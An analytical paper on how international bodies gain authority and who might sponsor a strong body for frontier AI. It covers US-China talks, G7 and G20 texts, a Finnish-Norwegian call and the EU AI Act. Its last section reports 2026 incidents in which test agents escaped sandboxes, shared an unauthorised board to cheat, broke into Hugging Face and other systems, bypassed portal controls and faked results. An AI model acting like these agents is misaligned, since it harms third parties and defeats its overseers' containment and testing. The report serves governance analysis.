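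International staff influenced the outcome in six of the cases, but only weakly in four of them. National officials usually wrote the rules. Bank supervisors did so in Basel, and an American-led group drew up the FATF's criteria. Expertise mattered in nearly every case, but most of the experts worked for governments.

The order is often wrong too, because a solution may exist before anyone raises the problem. European supervisors had designed risk weights before Mexico ran out of dollars, and the UN had a treaty on terrorist financing two years before the September 11 attacks. In a more accurate account, experts, mostly national ones, often have a proposal ready, a shock or an old complaint draws attention to it, and a sponsor gets the others to accept it. The three cases without a strong sponsor remain exceptions.

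### Why twelve rows prove little

Twelve steps are too few to separate the effects of three causes. Even if each cause is rated only as strong or not strong, there are eight possible combinations, and the table contains five. It has no case of a strong shock alone, strong staff alone, or a strong sponsor with strong staff but no strong shock. The rows also aren't independent, because four of the eight bodies or regimes appear twice and many of the same governments belong to all eight.

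A worse problem is selection bias. The table includes only steps that succeeded, which can make a common circumstance look like a cause. Suppose 75 of 100 weak bodies have a willing sponsor, and a fifth of the bodies become strong whether or not they have one. That gives 15 strong bodies with a sponsor and five without. A historian who studies only those 20 will find a sponsor in 75% of them, the same share as in the table, even though sponsors made no difference in this example.

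Avoiding this mistake requires knowing how many bodies had a sponsor and stayed soft, but nobody seems to have counted them. Membership is easier to count. Each member of the former G8 (the G7 plus Russia), including the United States, belongs to between 47 and 59 of the 149 informal bodies that Vabulas and Snidal identified, and most of the 149 have stayed informal. So powerful members are common among bodies that did not harden, though a state can belong to a body without sponsoring it.

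One cause can also lead to another. In all four rows where both sponsor and shock are strong, the shock probably made the sponsor more willing to act, as the debt crisis did with Congress. Sponsors can also add staff, as when Volcker's initiative led to a larger Basel secretariat. Giving each cause its own column hides these links and may lead readers to credit a sponsor with a change that a shock set off.

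The United States was a sponsor in eight of the nine rows with a strong sponsor. All twelve steps fall between 1986 and 2015, when the United States was the richest large country and usually wanted open markets. These cases therefore can't show whether any dominant power would behave this way, or only the United States in that period. Larger samples don't remove this problem. *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks 2019) covers 76 organisations but is described in its own text as, in the long view, a study of "a single case", the liberal order after the Second World War, which American dominance helped to sustain.

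### What the large datasets add

Larger datasets reduce selection bias because they include organisations that stayed weak. Hooghe and her co-authors used the *Measurement of International Authority* data, which scores organisations from 0 to 1 each year on delegation and on pooling (how far members give up their vetoes). They tested which factors were associated with a rise in either score within the same organisation.

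Results in Hooghe, Lenz and Marks's *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"* (2019) seem to count against the simplest version of sponsorship theory. An organisation did not gain significantly more delegation or pooling when its largest member became more dominant. Among 34 organisations that dealt with trade, greater dominance was associated with more pooling but not more delegation.

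These findings are stronger evidence against dominance as a cause than against sponsorship. The paper measured how far one member outweighed the rest, not whether it spent anything on the organisation. By that measure, the United States in 1955 was an ideal sponsor for the GATT, although it was keeping the GATT weak. Members' relative size also changes slowly, so a test that compares each organisation with its own past has little variation to use. The paper did not test shocks as a cause.

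The number of policy areas an organisation handled did matter. Going from five to fifteen typically added about 0.15 points to its delegation score and 0.10 to its pooling score. Public controversy over an organisation lowered both scores. Governments were also more protective of areas close to the core of the state, such as security and money. An organisation with a single task in one of these areas scored about 0.13 points lower on pooling than one with a single task in a field like trade or transport.

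Hooghe and colleagues also looked at expertise. In 15 of the organisations, the rules require some of the members' representatives to have professional qualifications. These organisations attracted about a third as much controversy on average. But when controversy arose, it held back their authority nearly as much as elsewhere, and the difference was not statistically significant. The measure covers national representatives, much like the supervisors in Basel, so it doesn't test whether permanent staff can widen their own mandates.

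About one in four of the informal bodies on Vabulas and Snidal's list took the first steps towards strength, and Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organisation that became informal. The chance of formalising seems to be falling. *Concert Governance* (Hagebölling, 2021) uses the same data to show that the number of informal bodies more than quadrupled between 1987 and 2017, while about as many formalised at the end of the period as at the start. The chance for any one body therefore fell to roughly a quarter of its earlier level. Part of the fall may be because many of these bodies are still young. The data also don't record who pushed for each change.

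Roger tested how governments choose between creating formal and informal organisations. In his sample of 90, a typical increase (one standard deviation) in the role of independent regulators made an informal organisation about 20 percentage points more likely. A similar increase in the number of domestic actors who could block a treaty added about 13 points. An informal organisation was about 15 points less likely where members had more opportunity to cheat.

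His results fit the Basel Committee, which independent central bankers created and kept informal. But they concern how organisations begin, not how they become stronger later, and the sample includes only organisations that 25 mostly rich countries founded among themselves. He also gave larger economies more weight when he calculated the influence of regulators and domestic opponents. This builds in the assumption that powerful states matter more, so the results can't independently confirm it.

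### Do states harden rules whenever cooperation pays?

Roger's finding about cheating supports a rival to all three explanations, the functional explanation, in which governments strengthen a body when they gain more from cooperation than they lose in freedom, whoever leads. If it is right, powerful backers, crises and expert staff matter much less, because governments would eventually have found another way to adopt a rule that benefited them.

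*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks 2015) explains why larger and broader organisations might need more authority. They are more complex, so reaching agreements takes more time and effort, some of which members can save by delegating work to staff or courts. Vetoes are also more likely to block a proposal as members join. If each member independently accepts a proposal with a probability of 95%, all members accept it about 74% of the time when there are six, but only about 24% of the time when there are 28. Members who want decisions then have a reason to give up their vetoes. Across organisations, the number of members is the best predictor of pooling in the data of Hooghe and her co-authors.

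The functional explanation fits several cases in the table. Sunstein cites estimates that the ozone rules were worth far more to the United States than they cost, but that the Kyoto Protocol was not. It also fits the CSCE's inspections, which had no strong sponsor but presumably made both alliances less afraid of a surprise attack.

Hagebölling likewise thinks that changing needs are the main reason informal bodies formalise. China, Japan and South Korea, for example, gave their three-way summit a secretariat in 2010 after expanding its work. But a need for more capacity does not always lead to a stronger body. The G20's agenda also grew a great deal, yet its members have refused to create a permanent secretariat, which France's president proposed in 2010. They manage with rotating chairs, leaders' personal representatives and better communications technology.

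It is also hard to test whether governments benefit from cooperation. Anyone can say afterwards that a rule must have benefited the governments that adopted it, so a test needs a measure of the gains that doesn't depend on the outcome. Trade between members is an obvious measure, since countries that trade more should gain more from strong trade rules. Hooghe and colleagues found no effect of trade on delegation or pooling once they controlled for other factors. The effect of policy scope is better evidence, but governments that want deep cooperation may both widen an organisation's work and strengthen its powers. Hooghe and colleagues tried to rule this out by predicting scope from how similar the members were and how open-ended the founding agreement was. The link between scope and powers held, but similar members may also trust an organisation with more power whatever its scope.

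It is also unclear from the theory who must gain from cooperation. Where a sponsor has go-it-alone power, as in the founding of the WTO, hardening requires that the sponsor gain, but not that everyone does. Hooghe and colleagues do not study such struggles over who gains. They also think function alone is not enough of an explanation, since governments give up less control when their people do not feel part of a common community.

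The functional explanation only partly accounts for what happened to the WTO's appeals system. Members presumably gain about as much from enforceable rulings now as they did in 1995, yet one government disabled the tribunal. Some members then rebuilt binding appeals among themselves, as the theory predicts, but most have not joined them.

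## Who could sponsor a strong body for frontier AI

In the earlier cases, sponsors paid for a body, threatened to withhold market access from countries that stayed out, or accepted limits on their own firms. The United States did all three for ozone. Any government that wants to sponsor a strong body for frontier AI should be doing at least one of these.

By the end of November 2026, leaders from 20 countries had called for more international control of frontier AI. The United States and China, which have the most power over the technology, had agreed to little more than talks.

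### American leverage and American objections

The United States has more control over frontier AI than it had over trade or banking in the 1980s. American companies build most of the leading models, and Nvidia, also American, designs most of the chips that train them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced American chips in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States.

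Chips give Washington less leverage over China itself. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies are ordering few of them while they build up their own industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind, but a threat to cut off sales works poorly when China is already buying so little. It works much better on countries that have no chip industry.

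The government can also restrain American companies. In June it temporarily halted two models from Anthropic, a leading developer, on security grounds, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). But it normally relies on companies to voluntarily submit their strongest models for testing.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence follows the same approach. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it gives Washington no rule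 to export comparable to the 1983 law, which already bound American banks when Washington asked other countries to raise their own capital requirements.

American officials have also argued against an international body. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected international bodies' attempts to assert central control over AI. A year later, a White House official said Washington would press the other G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Later that month, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share its lead, which he put at one to two years, with China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

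Trump sounded more open to rules in November. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He said he would accept "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". These remarks are consistent with his earlier ones if he wants rules that cost American companies little.

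Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into such rules and "then roll those out to the world", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The Americans and British did something close to this with bank capital in 1987.

Congress could also push the United States towards sponsorship, as it did when it made stricter bank rules a condition of the IMF money. Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections of November 2026, and some Democrats want far stricter AI rules than the president does. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects the new Congress to complicate the administration's China policy through hearings and investigations,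 though she thinks the president's preferences will still count. It also reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But Ansari is only one member, a president can veto a bill, and Congress has no bank rescue to bargain over this time.

### China's own proposal

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. His government offered to host its headquarters in Shanghai, which would be one way of funding it. But Li's proposal was mostly about coordinating policy and giving developing countries access to AI. Such an organisation could gain many members without ever inspecting a Chinese or American laboratory.

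China also has reasons to distrust a slowdown, since it would stay in second place if both countries stopped where they are. In late summer 2026 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI. It also criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Trump says that the Chinese want to stop American progress. Each government would probably welcome limits that mainly restricted the other.

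China also has some leverage. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and it has suspended but not lifted a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. That suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. So far China has used its minerals to fight tariffs and chip controls, which is ordinary trade bargaining. To count as a sponsor, it would have to supply or withhold them depending on whether other countries accept AI rules.

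### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

Drezner's two great powers were the United States and the EU. For frontier AI, the two that matter most are probably the United States and China. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Some of the results appear in official statements and others are known only from what one side told reporters, a difference that matters a good deal.

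| Occasion, 2026 | In an official statement or prepared text | Only in spoken remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit, May | China: the two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Bessent: American practices will spread to the world |
| Washington summit, September | Both: a dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | Trump: no brakes, and no sharing of the American lead |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November | United States: expected exchanges on testing models and keeping human control | None |
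| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | China: more cooperation on AI, which must stay under human control | Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions; Trump: "joint guardrails" |

In May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced only that China and the U.S. would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The September agreement went further by creating a channel that officials could use in an emergency. But neither side explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what one government would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

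Bessent gave some details in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. According to VOA, he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

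Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This is the best-known result of the Shenzhen talks but the least documented, since no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't mention the military.

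Bessent's wording was loose. He spoke of "any military decisions", which would cover a drone choosing a target, and then of "major military actions", which would cover perhaps only the start of a campaign. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Precedents for this kind of understanding are mixed. American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president. A channel that depends on two leaders getting on well may end when either leaves office.

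The US–China climate announcement of 2014, which helped bring about the Paris Agreement, is a more encouraging precedent. But it contained a percentage and two dates that other governments could compare with their own plans, whereas the AI texts of 2026 contain no threshold, deadline or definition that a third country could adopt. On the three scales of hardening, the AI texts are close to zero on precision and delegation, and probably on obligation too.

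### The G7's questionnaire and the G20's principles

The G7 created the FATF, and the G20 strengthened the Financial Stability Board, so both groups have sponsored bodies before. The G7 started early on AI, launching the Hiroshima process under Japan's presidency in 2023. That October it published guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, in which companies answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, test their models and handle incidents. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, filed the first reports that spring.

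Publishing the answers lets outsiders compare companies, which is a small step in delegation, but the companies still report on themselves. The FATF soon moved on to checks by other members, and a similar step for AI would need G7 governments to want it. The G7 is divided, and of its seven members, only Canada and Germany were among the first signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian call for an international institution.

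In early September 2026, by contrast, technology ministers from all G20 members, including China and Russia, met in North Carolina and endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American text. It asks governments to make rules sector by sector, work closely with companies when they assess new technologies, and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The principles are not binding, but US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that winning everyone's support took an "enormous amount of work", according to Business Standard. So the United States did use its political influence to get an international AI text adopted, but it did so to keep institutions weak.

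Some of those present wanted more. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, warned of new threats and asked for close international coordination. InfoCom reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind raised the need for international standards and oversight. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, said governments should regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm.

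G20 leaders have not yet adopted the principles. They are due to meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. In October the group's foreign ministers could not agree on any joint text, so the American hosts issued their own statement, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*. The leaders may also struggle to agree, though AI divided the members less in September than the wars did in October.

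Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the United States. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during that year. A government that holds the presidency can set the agenda and write drafts, much as the IAEA's secretariat did, but it can't make the United States or China agree to them.

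### The Finnish–Norwegian call

The clearest request for a strong body comes from smaller countries. On 21 September 2026, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) after several incidents in which AI systems had broken out of tests.

The leaders who signed the Call ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

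The first list had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Some reports count 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. France was not on the list, and a day later Stanciuc also counted it among the absentees, with the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. The Call remains open to other leaders, so the list may have grown.

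Germany, Canada and Australia had endorsed the Carolina Principles less than three weeks earlier. They could argue that the principles cover national regulators, not international institutions, but it is hard to believe Washington saw it that way. A simpler explanation is that signing either text committed them to little. The Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

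Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Like the IAEA, it would set standards and check whether countries kept to them, but its sponsors have less leverage. When President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, the United States had reactors and nuclear fuel that other countries wanted. Washington supplied them on condition that the buyers accept inspections. Norway and Finland have nothing comparable to offer a country that does not want inspectors in its data centres.

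New treaties usually need a dominant power as sponsor, but middle powers have made binding law without one. Canada and Norway led the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which most countries have joined, though the United States, China and Russia have not. But the ban depended on countries giving up their own weapons, and it had little power to inspect. It has also proved fragile, as Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the AI Call, have left the treaty because they fear Russia. Countries may be just as unwilling to keep limits on AI that their rivals ignore.

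Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He thinks the EU and the American government could restrain them now by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer attacks, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports. He may be too optimistic about how quickly courts work, but he is right that the EU already has a law to enforce.

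### What access to the European market can buy

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. It can also order the company to withdraw a model from the European market. So the EU already makes market access depend on safety tests, although companies run most of the tests themselves.

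How much the EU can demand depends on what its market is worth to a company. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $10 billion in profit, $2 billion of it from the EU. If European safety tests cost $0.4 billion, including the delay, the developer will pay for them. But if the EU told the developer to hold the model back everywhere until an international body approved it, and the delay cost $3 billion worldwide, the developer would do better to leave Europe.

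A coalition could demand more. If the 12 non-EU countries that signed the Call brought the developer another $1.2 billion in profit and made the same demand, leaving all these markets would cost it $3.2 billion, and it would wait for approval. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the number and size of the countries behind a rule matter more than how strongly each one supports it.

Market access also gives governments power only over models that a company wants to sell to their residents, and no coalition can close that gap. A company that trains a dangerous model in Texas and uses it only for its own research isn't selling it to anyone in Europe. For such models, control over chips and data centres matters more, and the EU has little of either.

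In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues propose using market access to enforce AI safety rules internationally. An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether each one enforced minimum safety rules. Members would ban imports that contain AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries chips. This would work much like the FATF's blacklist and would need the same kind of sponsor, because a blacklist puts little pressure on countries if the largest markets ignore it.

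The EU has tried something similar with aircraft. In 2012 it began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of all flights to and from its airports. China told its airlines not to take part, and Congress passed a law that let the US government forbid American airlines to comply. Before the end of the year, the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. In 2016 the UN's aviation agency adopted a much weaker worldwide scheme. European pressure probably helped to produce an international rule, but the larger powers decided how strict it was.

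The United States would probably retaliate over AI too. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations hurt American technology companies. European firms need American chips, so the threat is serious. The EU made real sacrifices for Kyoto and would have to do so again for AI, probably in a dispute with the United States.

### Is there a sponsor?

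One reason for optimism is that American policy can change quickly, as it did over the ozone fund in 1990. Trump went from refusing to slow AI development in September to talking about joint regulations in November. If Washington decided to act, it would have go-it-alone power over most of the world, because few countries can build frontier AI without American chips. American developers might also support it, since those that accept outside auditors have a reason to want the same for their foreign rivals, like American banks in the 1980s. Altman and Hassabis have already asked for international standards.

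A sceptic would reply that only the tone has changed. The tighter chip rules and the Carolina Principles are written down, while the "joint guardrails" come from a press conference. Trump also opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports, which seems to rule out a body with powers of its own. The incentives are poor too. The United States stood to gain from acting alone on ozone, but on AI Trump believes that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that thinks this will see limits on its own companies as a big disadvantage and accept them only if it is sure that its rival is bound too. The EU and the signatories of the Call are more willing, but they can't stop an American or Chinese company from training a model at home.

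The sceptic has the better case for now. As of the end of November 2026, the United States could sponsor a strong body for frontier AI but does not want to, and the several willing sponsors are too weak to do it alone. The early GATT was in a similar position, and American officials took decades to want stronger trade rules. A new president or a bad enough accident could change their minds about AI much sooner.

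The best sign that the United States had become a sponsor would be an offer to sell chips to countries that accept outside inspection of their data centres, and a refusal to sell to those that don't. Washington did the same with nuclear fuel. Officials could attach this condition to the licences introduced in November, for example when approving a shipment to Singapore or Brazil. At present the licences are meant to keep the chips away from Chinese companies.

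A law that made the White House Accord's outside audits compulsory would also count, especially if it directed American officials to seek the same rule abroad, as the 1983 banking act did. The equivalent for the United States and China together would be a published text that defined a serious incident and set a deadline for reporting it. The EU could show it was willing to sponsor a body by ordering a leading American model off its market for failing a safety test, and keeping to that decision when the United States threatened tariffs.

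The text from Miami is the first thing to check. If G20 leaders adopt the Carolina Principles with the advice against new regulatory bodies, the United States will still be working against a strong body. If that advice is removed at American request, the US position will have started to change.

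## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 amount to a hardening shock

A bad accident could lead the United States to sponsor an international AI body sooner than lobbying could. Many small accidents happened in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own by operating software) entered company and government computer systems without permission. By early December, these incidents had led to pauses in training, public disclosures and several proposals for an international body, but no binding international rule.

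### What the agents did

The largest incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) says that it had reduced the models' usual refusals to carry out cyberattacks and had given them no direct access to the internet. The models still found a way to reach it. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. They also got into four accounts on other services.

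OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments shared an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage, so evidence on those comes mostly from the two companies.

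Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the agents had gained administrator control over parts of the company's internal systems and could have changed its private code. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace passwords, but found no sign that the agents had altered public models or data.

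Another OpenAI agent got past the controls on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that investigators found no patient records among them. In other tests, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked it, and another made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page by mid-October. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

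The incidents also involved developers other than OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies during Anthropic's own tests, according to TechRadar's *Des agents d'OpenAI ont désactivé leurs protections*. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI, Google and 100+ Companies Urge Joint Action Against AI Cyber Threats* mentions a reported break-in by Meta's agents but gives few details. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

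Several other incidents reported since October were deliberate attacks by outsiders using AI. In late October and early November, an agent tried for two weeks to steal passwords from Perplexity, an AI search company. It failed, but related attacks succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). The attacker wanted access to two of the newest frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After "Offensive Agentic" Security Incident* reports that an attacker using agents took customers' names and email addresses from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. Around the start of December, the Canadian government said that an AI-enabled attack had hit some of its systems.

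This difference affects which rule would help. Better isolation of test environments might have stopped the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would not stop a criminal who already has a capable agent.

### The three conditions

Earlier shocks hardened international rules most when the losses fell on countries that could change those rules, governments blamed a gap in the rules, and someone had a usable proposal. The 2026 incidents only partly meet these conditions.

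The United States could change the rules, and the developers that caused the best-documented incidents are American. But the losses were small. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Australia and Canada have more reason to complain, but neither is a dominant power.

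Governments disagree about whether a lack of international rules was to blame for the incidents. The leaders who signed the Finnish–Norwegian call in September argued for an international institution, citing AI systems that had evaded safeguards and entered real systems. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in October that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. This is surprising because the Commission's president had signed the September call, though one can think a law is sufficient at home and still want others to have one.

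More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Google, blamed weak defences. In their joint letter, which OpenAI published, they asked governments for coordinated, well-funded cyber defence and asked them to "impose costs on attackers".

Proposals existed before the summer, but they were vague. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* points out that the call did not specify what the lines should be. Governments have not agreed on any, with a few weeks left before the deadline.

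A more specific proposal came three months after the Hugging Face attack. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. Containment means limiting what a model can reach, whatever it tries to do. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the scientists want developers to keep such models off outside networks at first. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* says developers would also have to report every containment failure to the body, which would keep a registry and eventually publish it.

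The registry addresses a gap in disclosure that the incidents exposed. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, studied 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 12% named the exact model and version.

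But the scientists give the body no legal power over anyone in their letter, and they ask for it to be worked out with governments and security experts, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). Negotiators would still have to decide what counts as a containment failure, who may inspect a laboratory, and what happens to a company that hides a failure.

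### What had changed by December

Companies responded first. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face attack and tightened its test environments. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent escaped again in September and OpenAI paused training for a second time. That pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. OpenAI also cancelled the planned launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after worrying test results. *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (The Tribune) reports that by the end of October the company was monitoring all training runs that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations of models at least as capable as its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra. These steps were costly, but OpenAI can reverse them, and they don't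 bind its competitors.

Governments mostly investigated or spent money. Spain's data protection agency began investigating a data breach attributed to an AI agent (Townsend, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, 2026). Canada and Germany promised up to $300 million for Bengio's work on safer AI (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). On 11 October the Trump administration lifted its block on American developers giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. This allows a foreign government's testers to examine more models early, but the developers still decide whether to cooperate.

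Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. But the law counts a loss of control over a model as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured, so it may not cover most of this year's incidents.

The international results are weaker still. Apart from the Finnish–Norwegian call and the US–China channel for AI incidents, the main initiative comes from Canada, whose prime minister, Mark Carney, wants a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with other G7 ministers in September and said the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

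The attack on Canada's government affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December Solomon said the attack had made a global board more urgent. Asked whether the board would definitely exist, he said Canada was working with its allies.

### A Herstatt for AI?

These events can be read as the AI equivalent of the 1974 failure of Herstatt bank, which led bank supervisors to form a committee but not to agree on a capital standard. The standard took another 14 years and a much more expensive crisis. On this reading, the incidents of 2026 are enough for governments to found a forum, but not enough for them to accept binding rules. Canada's choice of the Financial Stability Board as a model supports this, since the board's charter creates no legal obligations.

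Even that comparison may be too optimistic. The central bank governors set up the Basel Committee by the end of 1974, about six months after Herstatt failed. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, no government has confirmed that a comparable forum for AI will exist. The governors also shared an interest in calming the markets, whereas the two leading AI powers are rivals.

The other reading is that the incidents show a need for better engineering. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI.

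OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes a letter in which the scientists themselves call some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". OpenAI says that in a simulation of the July attack, its new monitoring raised the alarm about half an hour after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the real agents breached Hugging Face. During the September escape, its systems flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person was looking at it three minutes later.

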